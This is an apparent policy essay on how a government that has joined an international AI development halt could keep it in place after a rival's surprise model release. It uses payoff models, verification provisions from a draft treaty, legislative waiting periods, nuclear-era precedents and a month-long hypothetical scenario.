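The model's formulas give the minimum harm from losing control that would make pausing worthwhile, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The figures below assume that the winner takes everything.

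| Position of the pausing country | Low uncertainty | Moderate uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Level with a rival that also pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Level with a rival that races | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| Behind a rival that races, with a 20% chance of winning if both race | 14.8 | 4.1 |

A country may well think extinction is fifteen times as bad as winning is good, so pausing alone is not absurd even in the worst case shown. But pausing alone is much harder to justify than pausing together, and falling behind makes it even harder.

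The model doesn't really describe a halt, because someone always builds superintelligence in it. A country that pauses keeps some chance of building it safely itself, and that chance is the only benefit of pausing alone. If the pausing country had no chance of winning, the risk of catastrophe would be 15 per cent whether it paused or raced. Catastrophe would then cancel out of the comparison, as in Tan's model, and racing would always be better. To represent a real halt, the model would need an outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence, and that outcome would have to become more likely when one country stops.

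Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are taking loss of control more seriously, which would make a joint pause more likely. One of their examples is Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had revoked more than a year before they wrote.

Dung also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and Rendall and colleagues' article, so the agreement between these papers is not independent confirmation. Two of Dung's co-authors on *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* work for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

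Rendall and colleagues argue against racing without using a formal model. Their case relies a good deal on doubt that China is already racing, and a Chinese breakthrough during a halt would weaken that doubt.

All these models also treat a country as a single player, which leaves out the domestic pressure on its leaders.

### Which inputs a shock should change

A rival's new model is mainly evidence about how likely the rival is to succeed. Suppose the rival's estimated chance of success rises from 10 to 31 per cent, as in the earlier example of Bayes' theorem. In the worked example, the expected loss from holding then rises from 7.2 to 22.3, which is still below the 30.5 for resuming.

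A shock that makes holding more dangerous can also make resuming less useful. Restarting takes months, so if the rival is further ahead than people believed, it is more likely to finish first anyway. If it came first in 60 per cent of controlled outcomes instead of 30, the expected loss from resuming would be 37.0, and the threshold for resuming would rise from 42 to 51 per cent.

Most releases provide little evidence about whether anyone can control superintelligence. An accident might provide more, but how the state should respond depends on the cause. The state has more reason to resume if the rival was simply careless, as the last row of the first table shows, and more reason to hold if the accident suggests that such systems are hard for anyone to control. For example, if control fails 60 per cent of the time when the rival works alone and 70 per cent of the time in a race, the threshold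 is about 54 per cent.

The losses of 100 and 60 should hardly change, because a rival's government does not become more or less cruel when one of its companies releases a better model. If officials describe the rival's victory as much worse than they did a week earlier, they are probably reacting to the alarm rather than to new evidence.

### Negotiation, enforcement and defence

A state could also keep the halt for a few months while it offered the rival a deal. If the talks failed, it would resume in a worse position, with a loss of 37.0 instead of the 30.5 from resuming at once. If they succeeded and removed the danger, the loss would be close to zero. Talking first is better if the chance of success is more than about 18 per cent, provided the rival is unlikely to finish during the talks. Bessent's claim that the Chinese will not pause implies that this chance is near zero.

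One possible offer is to share the benefits. In Tan's model with the numbers used earlier, a country does better by deploying first once the prize is worth more than 20. If the loser were guaranteed 40 per cent of the prize, that threshold would rise to 100, and with equal shares neither country would have any reason to go first. But it is hard to see what would make a country with superintelligence keep such a promise.

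Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety research. A state could do this without a deal, because it too would suffer if its rival lost control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Enforcement means lowering the rival's chance of success through sanctions, sabotage or, at the extreme, military strikes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that countries deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project to do so. If such action cut the rival's chance from 50 to 25 per cent, the expected loss from holding would fall from 36 to 18. But if it also created a 10 per cent risk of a war with a loss of 80, the expected loss would be 26. At a 20 per cent risk it would be 34, which is more than the loss from resuming.

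Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether such deterrence is wise. As AI projects become better protected against hacking and sabotage, missile strikes might be the only credible threat left. A government could also strike a data centre because it misunderstood what was happening inside. Deterrence would probably only delay dangerous systems, since better methods may eventually let developers build them without large data centres.

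The state could also prepare to live with a rival's more advanced AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They do not intend this to win the race or slow it down. If such defences halved the harm from a rival's controlled superintelligence, from 60 to 30, holding would be the better choice as long as the rival's chance of success was below 53 per cent, rather than 42 per cent.

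Nobody knows whether defences could achieve that against a superintelligence. They are more promising against the better but not superintelligent systems that a rival is likely to have in the first months after a shock, when the pressure to resume may be greatest. Defences might do much less against a system that nobody controls, so a state that relied on them would still need its rival to be careful.

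## What would help an AI halt hold after a rival's breakthrough?

Even if keeping a halt is the better choice, a government may abandon it before working that out. Six days after the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, Kennedy announced that the United States would too. American and British officials needed seven days to publish their first tests of Kimi K3, a model that was already on sale. After a similar shock during an AI halt, a government could easily decide whether to keep the halt before it had evidence of what the rival's model could do.

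A government can prepare for a rival's breakthrough by having more of the evidence ready, or by slowing the decision on whether to end the halt. No country has tried either with an AI halt, so the precedents come from other areas.

### Making a rival's progress less surprising

Tim Fist (2025) of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation that wants to speed up American science, told a House subcommittee on 8 April 2025 that DeepSeek's impact "caught Washington off guard". This happened even though DeepSeek had published its research and was known to rely on American chips. Officials at first had only DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do. The Chinese company Huawei had similarly surprised Washington in 2023 by releasing a phone with a more advanced Chinese-made chip than officials expected. Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, another witness, said he was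 "as stunned as all of you" at China's progress.

Fist wanted a permanent government team to assess foreign AI before it made headlines. The team would use research papers, code and intelligence to predict what unreleased models could do, and work out what those models meant for national security. It would need people who had built frontier models. Many of these people are in their twenties, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45.

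Such a team would do its work while people are deciding what a new model means. As the earlier Bayes' theorem example showed, a release that people expected should alarm them much less than a surprise. A trusted estimate might also narrow disagreements about who is ahead. Fist put DeepSeek about eight months behind the best American models, whereas David Sacks had said three to six months.

The record so far is mixed. CAISI tested K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, after its release in November 2025 and found that it was the most capable Chinese model but still behind the leading American ones. K3 still caused a shock eight months later, despite that public baseline. But CAISI was measuring existing models, while Fist was asking for forecasts.

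Honest assessments can also cause alarm. In July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at cyberattacks. The gap had shrunk that year, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (2026). If one country halted and its rival did not, every accurate report would show the rival gaining. The halting government would do well to publish at the start how much ground it expects to lose and by when, so that a report matching the forecast would not come as a surprise.

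Better information will not change what people want. The From the New World commentary *How DC Missed DeepSeek* complained that Washington noticed DeepSeek late and then kept making the same proposals.

A long halt would also erode the expertise such a team needs, because people would stop building frontier models. Hiring some of the idle researchers would help preserve that expertise and leave fewer of them with a reason to campaign against the halt. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

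### Briefing legislators in advance

Legislators who learn about a rival's advance from the news have good reason to ask what else the government missed. If officials had briefed them every few months, some could say publicly that they had expected the advance, which would make it harder to accuse the government of complacency.

Arms control offers a hopeful example. In 1985 the Senate set up a bipartisan group of senators to follow the nuclear talks with the Soviet Union. Three years later it voted 93 to 5 to approve the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Ronald Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist probably did at least as much as the group to win over sceptics.

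But well-informed legislators are not always cautious. Senator McMahon knew more about nuclear weapons than almost anyone else in Congress, and he pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb. Another senator went on television and revealed the secret debate about the bomb. Briefings on a rival's AI could also leak, probably starting with the most frightening parts.

### Requiring time and a vote

A law could require a waiting period, perhaps 30 days, and a vote in the legislature before a halt ends. This would stop a leader from lifting the halt overnight to show resolve, and some of the alarm might fade during the wait. Five months after the panic over R1, the Senate rejected an attempt to block state AI laws. But Truman took 130 days to decide on the hydrogen bomb, and the delay did not save the proposal to renounce it. A delay probably helps most when the alarm is exaggerated, and much less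 when the rival really is catching up.

Whether a restriction survives can depend on whether Congress must approve its removal or vote to block it. In 2017 Congress gave itself 30 days to block any easing of certain sanctions on Russia. When the Treasury moved to lift sanctions on the aluminium company Rusal, the House voted 362 to 53 against the change. Fifty-seven senators also wanted to stop it, but they needed 60, so the sanctions ended. If the law had required Congress to approve the change, the sanctions would have stayed.

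Presidents can also ignore such rules. A 2019 law required 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph one another's territory from the air. The Trump administration gave its notice of withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later argued that the requirement was unconstitutional. A halt would be safer if Congress also wrote it into domestic law. If a president then left the halt treaty, the ban would still apply until Congress repealed it.

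In Britain, Parliament can always change its own rules. A 2011 law required two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons to approve most early elections. Boris Johnson fell short three times in the autumn of 2019, and the Commons then passed a short bill by simple majority to hold an election. The rule had held for eight weeks after his first attempt. A similar delay in lifting an AI halt would be long enough to test a rival's model thoroughly, and perhaps to inspect where it was trained.

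### Commitments between parties and with allies

Party leaders could agree in advance to wait for the official assessment of a rival's breakthrough before calling for an end to the halt. A leader who waited would then have less to fear from opponents. Support from likely critics is especially valuable. The Joint Chiefs backed the 1963 test ban treaty once Kennedy promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong, and their support made it hard to call the treaty naive.

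But an agreement between leaders would not bind commentators, companies or candidates in the next election. The first prominent politician to break it might gain attention and campaign money. An agreement would also be harder to reach if Democrats and Republicans kept moving apart on AI, as polls suggest they did in 2026.

Allied governments can make an assessment more believable. Critics of an American president would find it harder to dismiss a reassuring result if British testers had helped produce it, as they did with K3. A promise to consult allies before ending the halt would also add some delay, but a leader in a hurry might break that promise. In 1961 Kennedy announced underground tests four days before the deadline he and the British prime minister had given Khrushchev.

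### Asking the rival

Some alarming reports will be false, and asking the accused country may be the quickest way to find out. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would make a country acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation was not good enough, the draft treaty's Executive Council could order an inspection, and the country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours.

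The weak point is that the Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would be suspicious but would not show what was inside the building. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

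A denial alone would be nearly worthless, since a cheating government would issue one too. Inspectors would need something they could check. For instance, the draft would let them rerun a data centre's declared work to see whether its records were true.

The channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September 2026 is much more modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it would let them alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A company's announcement of a better model might not count as an incident. The White House also wants to keep the arrangement limited. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global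 governance".

It also matters who represents each government. When the two countries discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted to trade and politics. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends pairing senior officials with specialists on both sides, and suggests that the two governments might promise to contact each other between meetings about urgent developments. Even then, one side may refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did when he declined to speak to the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

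### Responses that leave the halt in place

Leaders under pressure will want to announce something. Tighter chip controls are an obvious choice because they target the rival and both American parties tend to like them, but they would not satisfy everyone. At the 2025 hearing, Fist called export controls the main, and perhaps only, obstacle to China's reaching parity in AI. But Thierer said the United States would not "bottle up all Chinese AI advances" with them, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Congress investigates threats from China’s DeepSeek to U.S. national security*. Igor Patrick of the South China Morning Post reported that witnesses also wanted more money for American AI.

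Chip controls work slowly, because the rival keeps the chips it already has, and they can provoke retaliation. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after Washington tightened its chip rules. If China had joined the halt, new controls might look like an American breach, since the draft treaty presumes that members may sell one another AI chips. Controls make more sense against a country that stayed outside the halt.

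Better security for AI companies and data centres is much less provocative. It would stop a rival from stealing the halting state's models and chip designs, but few voters would notice it.

Spending on defence against AI attacks would address people's fears more directly. Fist proposed "pre-deployment hardening", in which developers warn the government and the operators of power grids, hospitals and similar systems about a new model's abilities, then use the model to find and repair weaknesses before others can exploit them. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos in 2026. By July, its Project Glasswing included 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

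A halt would undermine this plan, because Fist assumed that American companies would be at the frontier and so would discover new dangers first. During a halt, defenders might have to use older models than the attackers. If the rival's model was open-weight, they would be better off, since they could download it and use it for defence, much as Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The plan could also provoke a rival, because a system that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack, and the rival cannot easily tell which its owner intends.

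A government could also expand the uses of AI that the halt permits. The treaty draft would let people keep using existing models and encourage specialised systems for work such as drug discovery and robotics. Paying hospitals and factories to adopt them would ease the fear of economic decline, and AI companies would still have something to sell. It would do little to reassure people who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest.

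Permitted uses of AI also require chips, which a country could divert to forbidden training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips would make cheating much slower, but they propose keeping the chips under inspection so that people can go on benefiting from AI. A country might still worry if its rival's data centres grew quickly just after a shock.

### One month after an announcement

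Suppose the United States and China have both halted under a treaty like the MIRI draft, and American law requires 30 days' notice and a vote in both houses of Congress before development can resume. A Chinese company then announces a model that seems better than any in use. The company says it stayed below the treaty's limit on computing power. Outsiders cannot tell whether it hid a larger training run or found the kind of more efficient method that the treaty's research restrictions were supposed to prevent.

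#### The first day

By the afternoon, some politicians say that China has cheated and the halt has failed. The government publishes its latest forecast of Chinese capabilities and, if the new model exceeds the forecast, admits it. It formally asks China for an explanation and names a date for the first test results. Testers in the United States and allied countries ask for access. Officials brief the leaders of both parties, who already know the background.

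The government also has to avoid promising too much. If it says the model is nothing to worry about and the tests show otherwise, few people will believe its next statement.

#### The first week

China must acknowledge the request by Tuesday night and explain itself by Saturday. Even if the Council approves an inspection that day, inspectors may not get in until Sunday. If the testers work as fast as they did with K3, they would publish their first results the following Monday.

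So from Tuesday to Saturday the government may have almost nothing new to tell the public, while its critics have plenty to say. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that four days after K3 came out, analysts were suggesting it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". The official tests appeared three days later. In this example the government uses those days to announce measures it prepared in advance, such as money for repairing critical software and stronger security at data centres.

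The first test results will be rough. CAISI estimated K3's overall skill at cyberattacks from a single set of tasks, so the estimate was much less certain than its estimates for other models. If the Chinese company demonstrates the model but lets nobody use it, there may be no test results.

The halt would be most likely to break at this point without the law, because a president who could end it alone might do so before the first results arrived. Under the law, the president can still ask Congress to end the halt, which starts the 30 days.

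#### The rest of the month

What happens next depends on the findings. If the model is good at some tasks but well behind on others, as K3 was, the alarm may gradually fade. If the company did find a more efficient method, the treaty's limits are too loose, and the two governments would have to lower the ceiling on training and tighten the rules on research, which China could refuse to do. A refused inspection is the hardest case, because it leaves the government with neither reassuring evidence nor proof of cheating.

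Meanwhile, opponents of the halt know the earliest date of the vote, so they can time their advertising and lobbying for the week before it. Some American companies may want to use the Chinese model, and will ask why nobody in the United States is allowed to build a competitor.

By the third or fourth week, the halt is most likely to fail through an exemption for one large training run, under military control, to study what the rival might have. Supporters can say that the halt remains in force. In the nuclear cases, both American decisions to abandon restraint began with a limited step, Truman's with a feasibility study of the hydrogen bomb and Kennedy's with underground tests.

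China would probably see an exempted training run as the end of the deal and start its own. The law should therefore require the same notice and vote for an exemption as for ending the halt. A vote for one run would still be easier to win than a vote for a general return to development.

If China had never joined the treaty, it would not have to explain itself or allow inspections. The government would have to rely on its own intelligence and whatever testers could learn from the product, and the case for resuming would be stronger from the first day.

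### Is a rigid halt too dangerous, or too unattractive?

Some critics would say that if the rival really is close to superintelligence, a government that has to wait for inspectors, allies and a vote may lose its last chance to respond. Even Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

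Others doubt that governments would accept a rigid halt. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a country's view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than its views on most other subjects, so it will want a plausible way out. If a treaty leaves too little freedom, members are more likely to break it. MacCarthy and Schonander think the United States and China should not aim for a binding treaty yet. They would start with regular exchanges on testing and safety, and discuss limits only after these had built some trust.

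Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft. He considers an outside country that has just acquired enough chips for a frontier training run and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so with twelve months' notice, the outsider could have its data centre running for eight months before the departing country was free to compete. The MIRI draft would also make the departing country give up its large chip clusters.

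A more flexible halt has its own problems. Finke warns that a fixed expiry date would let companies prepare for a restart and organise their lobbying around that date. If no country outside the treaty could build frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw, citing the relative success of the 1922 naval treaty, which limited warships for about 14 years. Members might still be able to leave, because international law sometimes lets countries out of a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally, and he thinks an outsider close to overtaking the members might count as such a change.

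A notice period can also give diplomats time to change a government's mind. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the withdrawal just before it took effect and did not leave until 2003. It continued some of its nuclear work in the meantime, so the delay was only a partial success.

How dangerous rigid rules are depends on what they delay. A halted country would need months to rebuild its teams and train a new model, so waiting 30 days for evidence and a vote would usually add fairly little. The wait would matter much more if the rival were only weeks from superintelligence, but then a restart would probably come too late even without the delay. Giving up the chips is far more serious, because a country that regretted it could not quickly get them back. Legislators are likely to notice that risk before they vote for a halt.
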